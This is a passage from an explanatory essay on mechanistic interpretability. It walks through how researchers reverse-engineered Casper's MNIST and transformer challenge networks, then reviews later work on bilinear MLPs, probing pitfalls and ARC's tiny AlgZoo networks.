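This guess was the decisive insight, and nobody could have made it by browsing the dataset, because the negative of a 1 is a white square with a thin black stroke and no MNIST image looks like that. The guess came from the optimised images, which were used to form a hypothesis and not to confirm one, much as Geirhos and colleagues later recommended.

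The solvers now needed an exact rule. After some trial and error they scored each image by its similarity to the 1 minus its similarity to the anti-1, measuring similarity with a dot product (multiply the two images pixel by pixel and add up the results). If $x_i$ are the pixels of the image and $c_i$ those of the hint image, this is

$$\sum_i x_i c_i - \sum_i x_i (1 - c_i) = 2 \sum_i x_i \left(c_i - \tfrac12\right).$$

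The factor of 2 makes no difference, so they dropped it and used $s = \sum_i x_i (c_i - \tfrac12)$.

They checked each candidate score with a histogram, which showed whether the score separated the network's two classes, and a scatter plot, which showed how closely it tracked the first PCA direction. Neither check required Casper's labels. The scatter plot distinguished a nearly right formula from a bad one, so they could improve their guesses step by step.

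Their final rule puts an image in class 0 if

$$-17305 < s < -7762$$

and in class 1 otherwise. (The summary of the post has a slip and gives class 0 for both cases.) About 17,000 images lie above the band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. The rule gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of images.

That is about as high as a correct rule should get. The network's 95.58% accuracy is its agreement with Casper's secret rule on the test images, so the secret rule itself would have scored about the same. The small difference between the two figures means little, because the counts add up to MNIST's 60,000 training images, not its test set, and the solvers chose the two limits to fit the network.

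### Why a dot product matches a distance

Casper's own rule doesn't mention dot products or an anti-1. According to Casper, he labelled an image 1 if its L1 distance from the hint image was small or large, and 0 if it was medium. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels,

$$D = \sum_i \lvert x_i - c_i \rvert .$$

He accepted the solution as correct anyway, and a short calculation shows why.

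Suppose that every pixel $c_i$ of the hint image is either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and that the pixels $x_i$ of the other image lie between 0 and 1. Where $c_i$ is 0, the difference $\lvert x_i - c_i \rvert$ is $x_i$. Where $c_i$ is 1, it is $1 - x_i$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\lvert x_i - c_i \rvert = c_i - 2 x_i \left(c_i - \tfrac12\right).$$

Adding this up over all pixels gives

$$D = C - 2s, \qquad C = \sum_i c_i .$$

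$C$ is the total brightness of the hint image and never changes. The distance therefore falls by exactly 2 whenever the score rises by 1, and a band of medium scores is the same thing as a band of medium distances. An image with four pixels is enough to check this:

| Pixel | Template $c$ | Image $x$ | Absolute difference | $x(c - \tfrac12)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
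| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

The formula gives $2 - 2 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, which is the distance in the table.

The same reasoning explains the anti-1. For a black-and-white template, each pixel's difference from the template and its difference from the negative add up to 1. In the example, the negative is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the image's distance from it is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. "Far from the 1" and "close to the anti-1" are therefore the same condition. Casper's rule doesn't mention a negative image, but a network can detect large distances from a 1 with units that respond to the negative.

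It also explains the unhelpful 0. The factor $c_i - \tfrac12$ is $+\tfrac12$ on the stroke of the 1 and $-\tfrac12$ everywhere else, so $s$ is half the ink on the stroke minus half the ink off it. Among real digits, the lowest scores go to those with a lot of ink but little of it on the stroke, so a large, bold 0 can score as the digit most like an anti-1 even though a person would see no resemblance.

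The limits of the band don't fit pixel values between 0 and 1, because with 784 such pixels $s$ could never fall below −392. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn must have scored images with pixel values from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 turns the limits into about −68 and −30, so "medium" distances exceed $C$ by roughly 61 to 136. A black image is at distance $C$ exactly, which puts it in class 1 on the same side of the band as the 1s, so "looks like a 1" is a slightly loose description of that side.

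Real digits have grey edges, where the formula is only approximate. For a single pixel it overstates the difference by

$$2 \min(x_i, c_i)\,\bigl(1 - \max(x_i, c_i)\bigr).$$

This is zero if either pixel is pure black or pure white, and at most one half when both are mid-grey. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, so errors occur only in the few places where grey edges of the two digits overlap. The two rules can disagree about images very close to the edge of the band, but rarely about any others.

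### Ablating the two groups of units

A rule that predicts the labels is not yet a mechanism. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn claimed that 48 of the 200 units detect the 1, that 31 detect the anti-1, and that the other 121 do nothing useful. In simplified form, their account amounts to

$$d \approx a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - t_1) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t_2 - s) - k,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $k$ are positive and $t_1$ is greater than $t_2$. The first term stands for the 1 detectors and the second for the anti-1 detectors. For medium scores both are zero, and the constant $-k$ makes the label class 0. Well above $t_1$ or well below $t_2$, one of the terms outweighs the constant. No score can be above $t_1$ and below $t_2$ at once, which is why the points formed a V.

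If this is right, switching off the anti-1 detectors should move the images that resemble an anti-1 into class 0 and leave the others where they are. The solvers first tried to switch them off by setting their activations to zero, but this moved almost every image to class 1.

The reason was the baseline, which is what a group of units contributes to the logit difference when it detects nothing. The anti-1 detectors had a negative baseline, although the researchers had assumed that baselines were zero. Part of the constant $-k$ therefore came from these units, and zeroing them removed that part.

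Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose the anti-1 group contributes −3 when it detects nothing and +2 when it detects an anti-1, the 1 detectors contribute 5 for images like a 1 and otherwise 0, and everything else adds +1. The logit differences are then:

| Image | Intact network | Anti-1 group set to zero | Anti-1 group set to its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a 1 | 3 (class 1) | 6 (class 1) | 3 (class 1) |
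| Neither | −2 (class 0) | 1 (class 1) | −2 (class 0) |
| Like an anti-1 | 3 (class 1) | 1 (class 1) | −2 (class 0) |

Zero ablation changes the wrong images. The anti-1 images stay in class 1, and the neutral images move into it too. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the group detects class 0.

The solvers therefore replaced each unit's activation with its lowest value on any image in the dataset, which better represents "nothing detected". This time the results matched the prediction. For images closer to the anti-1, ablating the anti-1 detectors reduced agreement with the original labels to about 50%, while ablating the 1 detectors had barely any effect. For images closer to the 1, it was the other way round.

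The ablated network's output is probably not random, although the solvers describe 50% as random chance. If every image in one half of the data falls into class 0, the images already in class 0 keep their label, and these make up about half.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had a good reason to change their method after it gave the wrong answer. When they measured how much each group contributed to the logit difference on individual images, they could see the negative baseline, regardless of whether the new ablation would work. The split between the two halves of the data is also unlikely to be luck. But to find the right replacement value, they had to already know a good deal about the units and have a dataset in which to look for the minimum.

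### Swapping activations

Heimersheim then added a causal scrubbing test, which simultaneously makes all the swaps that the account permits. He replaced the activation of each of the 121 supposedly useless units with its activation on a random image. If an image was not on the 1 side of the band, he replaced the 1 detectors' activations with those from any other image not on that side. If it was on the 1 side, he used an image with a similar score. He treated the anti-1 detectors the same way, with the sides reversed.

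After all these swaps, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. The result hardly depended on how similar the scores had to be, and dropped below 93% only when he allowed them to differ by more than 1%. Since the classes are nearly equal in size, random labels would have agreed about half the time, so the account gets roughly 87% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Casper considered this the most compelling evidence in the solution.

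The account does not capture the remaining 6% or so of the behaviour. Some of it probably involves images near the edges of the band, where a small disturbance is enough to change the label.

The test also leaves out part of the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's account begins at the layer of 200 units and assumes that some of them respond to a 1 and others to an anti-1. It doesn't explain how the two convolutional layers produce those responses. Cammarata's team followed the weights from one layer to the next and rebuilt the circuit by hand, whereas Heimersheim and Hobbhahn established what their units respond to and how the output uses them, which was enough to recover the labelling function.

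### What the images and the hint contributed

Only two of the steps work without the MNIST images. The logit difference comes from the weights, and the visualisations come from the network alone, though it helps to know what a handwritten 1 looks like. PCA, choosing the band's limits, the minimum ablation and the causal scrubbing all need the images.

They also need suitable images. Suppose an investigator had the network but no digits, and fed it random noise with each pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The score $s$ of such an image averages $\tfrac12 C - 196$. For a stroke as thin as a 1, that is about −170, with a typical spread of only about 4, while the band ends at −68. Casper's rule would therefore put practically every noise image in class 1, on the anti-1 side. If the network followed the rule that far from its training data, the investigator would never see a class 0 label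 and would see only one arm of the V.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found the V and the two types of unit before they placed the hint image on the plot. Nearly everything they did after that relied on the image. They inverted it to get the anti-1, built the score from it, and used the score to decide which activations to swap.

Casper later regretted giving the image away, because one person had used it to find the labelling function by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs, without studying its internals. Recovering this rule is therefore weak evidence for interpretability methods in general, and the only certain contribution of the internal analysis was to explain the mechanism. The problem was still not trivial with the hint. Several other people who attempted one or both challenges told Casper they were stuck, though he had expected the challenges to remain unsolved for longer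 than they did.

Casper was nevertheless confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the image, and the PCA plot gives some support to this. Under his rule, the hint image's distance from the template is zero, the smallest possible, so it should have been at the very end of one arm, and it was. Since it is also one of the dataset's 60,000 images, anyone who looked up the most extreme image on each arm would have found it without being told.

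But they would not have known how much it mattered. Without the hint, an extreme 1 on one arm and an extreme 0 on the other could easily have suggested that the rule is about 1s and 0s. The visualisations of the anti-1 units are evidence against that, and a patient solver would probably have come back to them, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did. A blurry average of many 1s might also have scored fairly well as the template, and it is hard to tell how quickly someone would have replaced it with one particular image.

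Nobody seems to have published an attempt, by people or AI agents, to reverse-engineer Casper's network without the hint. A fair attempt would now be difficult because the solution has been on the web since 2023, and a language model may well have seen it in training. A new network with a new rule would be a better test.

### A version that needs neither images nor hint

The closest work to such an attempt is *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, in which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used Casper's task to check their method against a known answer. The method does not work on Casper's architecture, so they trained their own network on the task. They noted that the 2023 solution had required the dataset and a hint, whereas their method reads the rule from the weights alone.

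Their network contains a bilinear layer, which computes two weighted sums of its inputs for each unit and multiplies them together instead of applying a ReLU. Apart from bias terms, the logit difference is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs. A standard piece of linear algebra, the eigendecomposition, rewrites such a sum as

$$d = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern viewable as an image, and $\lambda_i$ shows how strongly that pattern counts and for which class. Computing $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ requires no input images.

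For the trained network, one $\lambda_i$ was large and positive and the rest were close to zero. The corresponding pattern showed the target digit, with opposite signs on the stroke and around it. An image that matches only one of these regions gives a large square, but if it matches both, their contributions partly cancel. Pearce and colleagues found this one pattern sufficient for the task. The few weaker patterns seemed to fit quirks of the training images and disappeared with heavier regularisation.

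It is an elegant result, but the architecture suits the rule unusually well. An image is in class 1 when its score $s$ lies outside a band, which one can also write as

$$(s - m)^2 > r^2,$$

where $m$ is the middle of the band and $r$ is half its width. A layer that squares weighted sums can compute this with a single pattern, where the ReLU network needed two groups of units. The formula also makes it plain why the network benefited from biases, as Pearce and colleagues report. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's band is centred near −12,500 and not at zero, and both the shift and the threshold require terms that don't come from squaring the input alone.

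The researchers also knew the labelling rule, so they could put the target digit next to the pattern and see that the two matched. That is much easier than deciding what an unfamiliar pattern means. They even describe a slightly different rule, which uses cosine similarity to the target or its negative instead of L1 distance. Dimming an image changes its L1 distance from the target but not its cosine similarity, so the two rules are not equivalent. Someone reading the weights without knowing the rule would have to choose between such descriptions, and couldn't do so from a picture of the template.

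This experiment shows that the rule can be present in the weights in a form that somebody could find without any MNIST images. It doesn't test Casper's belief about his own network. It also requires control over the architecture instead of knowledge of the data, and an investigator who receives a finished network usually doesn't have that control.

### Networks that recognise the digit

*Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, reported that a network that simply tells the ten digits apart is harder to reverse-engineer, even though its task is known. To the team's knowledge, nobody had a mechanistic account of how even very simple networks classify MNIST digits. The analysis is straightforward without a hidden layer, because each pixel just counts for or against each digit, but with even one hidden layer the units looked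 inscrutable.

Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 units. Many of the features looked like digit templates, often several for the same digit drawn in slightly different ways, and they raised the score of the correct digit. But the team could not tell whether the networks computed with these templates or the autoencoders had only grouped similar images. To reconstruct the activations well, the autoencoders needed either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once.

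Casper's network was trained on the same collection of images, and two types of unit explain most of what it does, probably because of the labelling function. His rule compares every image with one fixed template, so the network had to detect only that template and its negative. By contrast, no single template covers the many ways people write a 4 or a 7. The solvers of the challenge did not choose their problem, but Casper's rule can be stated in one sentence, and that simplicity may have helped them more than the image he regretted.

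## A transformer whose labelling rule could not be recovered

Casper's other challenge used a labelling rule that can be written in a dozen lines of code. The network is a one-layer transformer that takes two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, each from 0 to 112, and labels the pair 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. It labelled 97.27% of the other half correctly, and 98.6% of all pairs.

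Solvers got the network and a picture of two square grids, each with one cell for each pair. One grid shows the true labels and the other shows the network's labels. Both look like irregular horizontal bars cut off by curves, and the network's mistakes all lie near curved edges.

The solvers therefore knew more about the data than they had in the digit challenge. They could run the network on every possible input and see the correct label for each one, and lacked only the program that produced the labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on this challenge at the same hackathon and published their answer on 25 May 2023, again under the name StefanHex. They explained how the network works but didn't find the program, and they argued that nobody could find it by studying the network.

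### The rule

Casper later published the labelling function. It keeps a score that starts at zero and changes in four steps:

1. Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
2. Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
3. Calculate $x^{1.5}$, drop the decimals, take the remainder after dividing by 8, and add that remainder minus 5.
4. Add 5.5 if the score is now below −3 and $x + y < 133$.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise.

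Take the pair (38, 30). Here $x^2$ is 1,444 and $200\sqrt{30}$ is about 1,095, so step 1 adds nothing. In step 2, $y^2$ is 900, well below $600\sqrt{38}$, which is about 3,699, so the score falls to −2. In step 3, $38^{1.5}$ is about 234.2, and 234 leaves a remainder of 2, so the score falls by another 3 to −5. That is below −3, and 38 + 30 is less than 133, so step 4 raises the score to 0.5 and the label is 1. Other values of $y$ in the same row give different results:

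| Pair | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (38, 30) | 0 | −2 | −3 | +5.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (38, 57) | +3 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (38, 80) | +3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Step 3 depends only on $x$, so it shifts a whole row at once and produces the bars. The three inequalities produce the edges. Each row has one label throughout or changes label once or twice.

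Parts of this program cannot be determined even from a complete, error-free table of labels. Before step 4, the score is always a whole number no lower than −7. Adding 5.5 makes −4 and −5 positive and leaves −6 and −7 negative, but any other number between 5 and 6 would do the same. A solver could therefore find, at best, an equivalent program.

### Two filters and an AND

The transformer reads $x$, $y$ and a third symbol, and it outputs the label at the third position. The third symbol is always the same, so all the information about $x$ and $y$ has to reach that position through the attention layer. This layer has eight heads, and each one mixes information from the three positions in proportions that depend on the input.

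Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could see no pattern in these proportions, so they fixed them at their averages over all pairs. The altered network agreed with the original on 92.9% of pairs. They concluded that attention did nothing very interesting, and worked mostly with the altered network from then on. That conclusion was slightly generous, because the two networks disagreed on about 900 pairs, five times as many as the original gets wrong.

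Fixing the attention makes the mathematics much simpler. The activations at the third position, right after attention, become a plain sum,

$$r = c + a_x + b_y ,$$

where $c$ is constant, $a_x$ depends only on the first number and $b_y$ only on the second. Each is a list of 128 numbers. When the researchers applied PCA to these activations and coloured the points by label, they were surprised to find the two classes almost separated already. Two directions were enough. Labelling a pair 1 when it exceeded a threshold along both directions matched the original network on 97.4% of pairs, and the fixed-attention network on 97.9%.

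Because $r$ is a sum, its value along either direction is also a sum of one number for $x$ and one for $y$. Each direction therefore acts as a filter on the grid, and a pair passes if

$$f(x) + g(y) > t .$$

The network outputs 1 for pairs that pass both filters. The solvers could draw each filter as a picture, and the area where the two overlapped looked much like the network's grid. This description, which leaves out the varying attention, agrees with the original network on 91.5% of pairs. It consists of two thresholds and four lists of numbers (an $f$ and a $g$ for each filter), or about 450 numbers in place of 12,769 labels.

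After attention comes an MLP with 1,024 units. The output layer can only separate the classes with a single flat cut, which can't fit the corner of a region defined by two thresholds. The MLP reshapes the activations so that one cut is enough. This makes it roughly an AND gate, but only for activations like those the network normally produces. When the researchers added random vectors to the activations, their thresholds predicted the labels well for small changes but failed quickly for large ones.

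The solvers then used causal scrubbing, replacing the activations along the other 126 directions with values from random pairs, and those along the two important directions with values on the same side of the threshold. If a pair failed one filter, its result on the other shouldn't matter, so they randomised that too. About 94% of labels were still correct, compared with 98.6% for the untouched network. They estimated that one or two percentage points of the drop in accuracy came from ignoring a third direction, and two or three from treating the filters as on or off.

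This is strong evidence about how the network gets from the activations after attention to a label. The scrubbing did not cover the earlier step, which turns $x$ and $y$ into filter values, and any trace of Casper's formula would have to be in that step.

### Why they could not read off the rule

The filters are lists of numbers that follow no visible formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the others by interpolation. It could do this without calculating $x^{1.5}$ or taking remainders. Each value of $x$ occurs in about 56 training pairs, which is enough for the network to learn how that row behaves without learning the labelling rule.

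A rough calculation supports them. Imagine a program that stores the training labels of each row and places every change of label halfway between the two nearest training pairs that disagree. If half of the pairs are missing at random, there will be $L$ unseen cells just to the left of the true change and $R$ just to the right, where each of these is $k$ with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$. The program mislabels $\lvert L - R \rvert / 2$ cells, which averages two thirds of a cell per change. No row has more than two changes, so we should expect at most

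$$113 \times 2 \times \tfrac23 \approx 151$$

mistakes. The transformer made about 174 on the pairs it had not seen. A lookup table that knows nothing about squares, roots or remainders would do at least as well, so the network's high accuracy is no reason to think that it learned the rule.

The same reasoning suggests why the network learned the bars so well but made mistakes along the curves, a question Casper considered unsolved. Dozens of training pairs show what kind of row each one is, but only the few nearest the edge show exactly where its label changes.

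The solvers didn't regard the missing program as a failure of interpretability. They had set out to understand the network, and they didn't expect the original rule to improve their predictions of what it does. Casper had asked for the program, though, and one of his main aims had been to show how hard this kind of recovery is. He could have rejected the entry, but he accepted it because he found the explanation thorough and saw little room for improvement. He marked the challenge as solved "with an asterisk".

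### A different account of the same network

Two months later Rick Goldstein, then on a three-month interpretability grant, published *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. He argued that the network does contain a coherent algorithm and that its attention layer does something worth understanding.

In Goldstein's account, the network learns the pattern of each row and roughly where the label changes. Row 40, for example, is 0 up to $y = 64$ and 1 from 65 onwards, so a program can store the cutoff 64.5 for this row and check whether $y$ is larger. He thought that units in the MLP do this by "painting" parts of rows. Some push the right-hand part of a row towards 1, some push whole rows towards 1, and others push the left-hand or right-hand part towards 0. A row that starts with 1s and ends with 0s combines a push towards 1 along the whole row with a stronger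 push towards 0 on the right.

He kept one unit of each type and set everything else that feeds into the output to zero. The sum of the four units' contributions gave the same label as the full network for 98.7% of pairs.

He also looked at the attention heads one at a time. Fixing all eight at their averages gives 92.9% agreement, as before. Leaving head 2 intact raises this to 97.1%, and leaving head 4 intact as well raises it to 98.9%. No other head makes much difference on its own.

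Finally, Goldstein trained probes to read the two input numbers from the activations after attention. They identified $x$ in 100% of cases and $y$ in 78%; guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. He concluded that attention passes on $x$ in full but only a noisy version of $y$, so the network cannot place its cutoffs precisely. He also observed that the network never makes mistakes in rows with a single label and makes the most in rows with two label changes.

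### Analysis with the answer in hand

Goldstein already knew the labelling function because Casper had published it. He drew its three boundaries on his plots of the units, marked each row with its true pattern, and highlighted the points from a particular type of row. Someone who didn't know the rule couldn't have done any of this.

Not knowing the labelling rule hardly affects the result about attention. Goldstein measured agreement with the network's own labels, which doesn't require the rule. With only eight heads to choose from, he is also unlikely to have found two good ones by luck. Heads 2 and 4 recover six of the seven points lost by fixing attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had wrongly expected to find only noise there.

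The four units are weaker evidence. Goldstein chose them deliberately from about 45 billion possible sets of four and didn't report how well other sets do. Many sets might work, since he found that most of the other influential units resemble one of the four. More importantly, the test used the units' real activations, not his description of them. It shows that a few units carry nearly all the information needed for the label, but the result would have been 98.7% however he had described them.

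The probe for $x$ is also less impressive than it sounds, because with 128 activations to read 113 values from, a probe could probably tell most of the values apart even in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many cases where probes and other methods give plausible results on networks with random weights, and it recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. Goldstein didn't report such a comparison. The gap between 100% and 78% is more informative, since random weights would not systematically favour one number over the other.

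His knowledge of the rule matters most for his claims about where the cutoffs come from. For each of the four units, he calculated how much each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ adds to its input under average attention. For a unit that pushes towards 0 on the right, he added the contribution of each $x$ to that of $y = 133 - x$, so each total corresponds to a point on the line $x + y = 133$ from Casper's rule. The totals were roughly constant, which he took as a sign that the unit approximates the line.

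But any unit that switches on at about the right place in every row must have roughly the same total at every edge point, so memorised cutoffs would pass this test too. Goldstein noticed that 134 gave a flatter curve than 133 and wondered whether he was overfitting. He judged by eye whether the contributions rose or fell, on points he had selected using the rule, and couldn't tell for one of the four units.

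Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in general in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call it "what-then-where" because the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and then searches the network for where it might be running. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tried two different algorithms for it. Both passed a strict causal test perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways. In a larger experiment, fewer than 2% of the small networks had exactly one perfect match. Finding a candidate algorithm in a network is therefore weak evidence that it is the right one. Goldstein's account did not go through such a causal test.

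### Goldstein's own doubts

Goldstein acknowledged most of this. He wrote that he couldn't be certain his explanation was even partially correct, and noted that there is no solution manual to check it against.

Goldstein's main independent check was to build a transformer by hand. In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (2023), he describes how he set all the weights according to his hypothesis, with 26 MLP units instead of 1,024. The hand-built network labels all 12,769 pairs correctly. It needed a distinction between types of cutoff that he hadn't anticipated, because without it the effects at different edges interfered with one another. Like the hand-written curve detectors, it shows that an algorithm can do the job. Cammarata's team could also compare their copy with the original unit by unit, but Goldstein's network differs from the original in size and layout, so he had much less to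 compare.

He did compare the two networks with a linear probe on the activations after attention. The probe predicted the original network's labels 85.2% of the time but the hand-built network's only 75.5%, which counted against his hypothesis. When he changed how the hand-built network combines $x$ and $y$, its figure rose to 84.0%. He ended up slightly less confident in his hypothesis and unsure whether the original network combines the numbers in this way.

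He also raised the concern that, if his mechanism is right and the earlier one is wrong, a wrong explanation had passed causal scrubbing, the most rigorous test available. This is probably too pessimistic, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn scrubbed only the computation from the activations after attention to the output, and the two accounts disagree mainly about what happens before that and what to call the result.

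In the comments, Goldstein wrote that he had at first thought their explanation of the transformer might be mostly wrong. With the digit classifier, the first paragraph of their summary had convinced him. Anyone can check a recovered rule by running it, but an informed reader may still doubt a description of a mechanism without a rule, even when it fits the evidence well.

### Interpolation or algorithm

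The two accounts are more similar than they sound. If $g(y)$ rises steadily with $y$, the condition $f(x) + g(y) > t$ holds when $y$ is above a cutoff, which $f(x)$ determines for each row. Such a filter is therefore equivalent to a list of row cutoffs. With a second filter that falls as $y$ rises, a row can have 1s in the middle and 0s at both ends.

The one real difference is that Goldstein's row-painting units can produce a row like 38, which has 1s at both ends and 0s in the middle, while two steady filters can't. Only nine of the 113 rows have this pattern, so the difference barely affects the percentages.

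Casper had written that the network interpolated between nearby points instead of developing a coherent algorithm. Goldstein replied in the comments that the network might do both, using a learned procedure for the row patterns and interpolation to place the cutoffs. Casper called the case for this structure compelling and offered another $500 to charity.

However, neither account contains anything like Casper's formula. In both, the network stores separate information about each of 113 rows and computes neither $x^{1.5}$ nor a remainder. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's conclusion that the network doesn't contain the rule still holds after the reanalysis. A firmer test would be to train a new network with entire rows left out, which it could label if it had learned the formula but not if it had only memorised the other rows. The challenge network can't be tested this way, because it was trained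 on half of all pairs, which almost certainly included every row many times.

The case led Casper to suspect that researchers' choice of convenient problems had encouraged a belief that networks find compact programs, when they may mostly interpolate. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, argues nearly the opposite, that deep learning works because it finds simple procedures built from reusable parts. Its leading example is modular addition, on the same numbers from 0 to 112. The network first memorises its training pairs and does no better than chance on new ones. With much more training, it switches fairly suddenly to the Fourier method and gets nearly everything right.

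The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the difference between the results. In modular addition, raising $x$ by 1 always changes the answer, so a network can't solve the task by interpolating between neighbouring pairs. Under Casper's rule, neighbours in a row nearly always have the same label, so interpolation already gives about 97% accuracy and finding the formula would add little. The two cases are compatible if networks tend to learn a compact procedure when easier ways of generalising fail. The essay presents its view as a hypothesis and acknowledges that the known examples don't show that networks always learn this way. Even on modular addition, separately trained networks can learn different algorithms.

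### Learning new facts from a network

Some researchers hope to learn about the world by reverse-engineering networks, an idea known as microscope AI. They would train a network on data that nobody understands, work out how it makes its predictions, and learn from the patterns it uses. Casper thought the transformer challenge weakened this hope, because even an excellent understanding of a network may not yield useful knowledge about the subject it was trained on.

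Suppose the labels had come from nature rather than Casper's code. A scientist who decoded the transformer would have a good summary of the data, including which rows behave alike and where their labels change. This could be a useful starting point, but the scientist would still have to find the law that generates the rows, and could have started from the table of labels instead.

*Life Sciences*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a more encouraging project with its partner Prima Mente. The researchers decoded a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples and found that it relied mainly on patterns in the length of DNA fragments. They used this finding to build a simple, readable classifier, which worked on an independent group of patients and did better than earlier types of biomarker. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences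 to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

The Alzheimer's researchers needed less from their network than Casper asked of his solvers. People could already name and measure fragment length, and only had to learn from the network that it mattered. The researchers could then test the idea on new patients without relying on their account of the network's internals. *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope*, from Georgia Tech's AMIR Lab, acknowledges that researchers can interpret features of biological models only as far as current biological knowledge allows. The transformer was a harder problem, because someone who had never thought of taking remainders of $x^{1.5}$ would have found nothing inside it to suggest the idea.

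## Tiny networks that resist explanation although their task is known

The solvers of Casper's transformer challenge had every input and its correct label, and lacked only the program that produced the labels. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a set of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The program behind the labels is known for these networks, and the tasks, input distribution and weights are all public.

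The largest of these networks that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. By comparison, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn decoded a layer of 200 units with 80,000 incoming connections in the digit classifier. Much of this difference in size comes from what ARC accepts as an explanation.

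### Finding the second-largest number

ARC spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of $n$ numbers and output the position of the second-largest, which is a classification task with $n$ classes. The numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of activations, the hidden state $h$, from each step to the next. The state starts at zero, and when the network reads a number $x$, the new state is

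$$h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(A x + B h) .$$

At each step, the weights $A$ multiply the new number and the weights $B$ multiply the old state. After the last number, a third set of weights maps the final state to one logit per position. The same weights apply at every step, so a network with $d$ units has only $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters.

For two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one, and two units are enough. ARC gives a set of weights that always produces the right answer. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the activations of the two units, reading a number $x$ changes them to

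$$u_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u_1 + u_2), \qquad u_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2 - x).$$

At the end, the logit is $u_1 - u_2$ for the first position and $u_2 - u_1$ for the second.

For the input (3, 1), the units receive 3 and −3 at the first step, which ReLU turns into the state (3, 0). At the second step, the first unit receives −3 + 1 = −2 and the second receives 3 − 1 = 2, so ReLU gives the state (0, 2). The logits are −2 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second position.

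The same thing happens with any two numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$. A ReLU unit cannot hold a negative value, so the network uses one unit for positive values and the other for negative ones. The final state is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$, so the logits are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$.

### The trained network with ten parameters

The trained version of this network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs. ARC first rescaled its units so that the input weights became 1 and −1, which changes none of the outputs. The remaining weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built network but different sizes. The recurrent weights have the form

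$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -p & q \\ r & -s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 < p, s \le 1 \le q, r .$$

Suppose the first number $x_0$ is positive. Only the first unit is active after the first step, and the final state is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - p x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(r x_0 - x_1)$. If $x_1$ is greater than $r x_0$, only the first unit is active and the network picks the first position. This is correct because $r$ is at least 1, so $x_1$ is the larger number. If $x_1$ is less than $p x_0$, only the second unit is active and the network picks the second position, which is correct for a similar reason.

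Between these limits both units are active, and the network compares $a_0 x_0$ with $a_1 x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on the weights. It would need $a_0 = a_1$ to be right every time, but training only brought them to within about one part in 2,048 of each other. A similar band exists for negative $x_0$, so every mistake involves two nearly equal numbers.

This is enough to calculate the error rate. On a plot of $x_1$ against $x_0$, the network's boundary deviates from the diagonal by an angle of about 1/4,096 on each side of the origin, or 1/2,048 in total. Pairs of normally distributed numbers fall in every direction from the origin equally often, so the share of mistakes is about

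$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to what ARC measured.

### Estimating accuracy without running the network

ARC calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate. It derives the accuracy from the network's structure, whereas sampling means running the network on random inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. For ARC, explaining why a trained network performs well means producing a good mechanistic estimate of how well it performs.

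ARC's *Competing with sampling* draws a strict distinction between sampling and mechanistic estimates. In its example, a network takes strings of $n$ bits, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because nothing in the explanation so far links those 100 inputs to any others.

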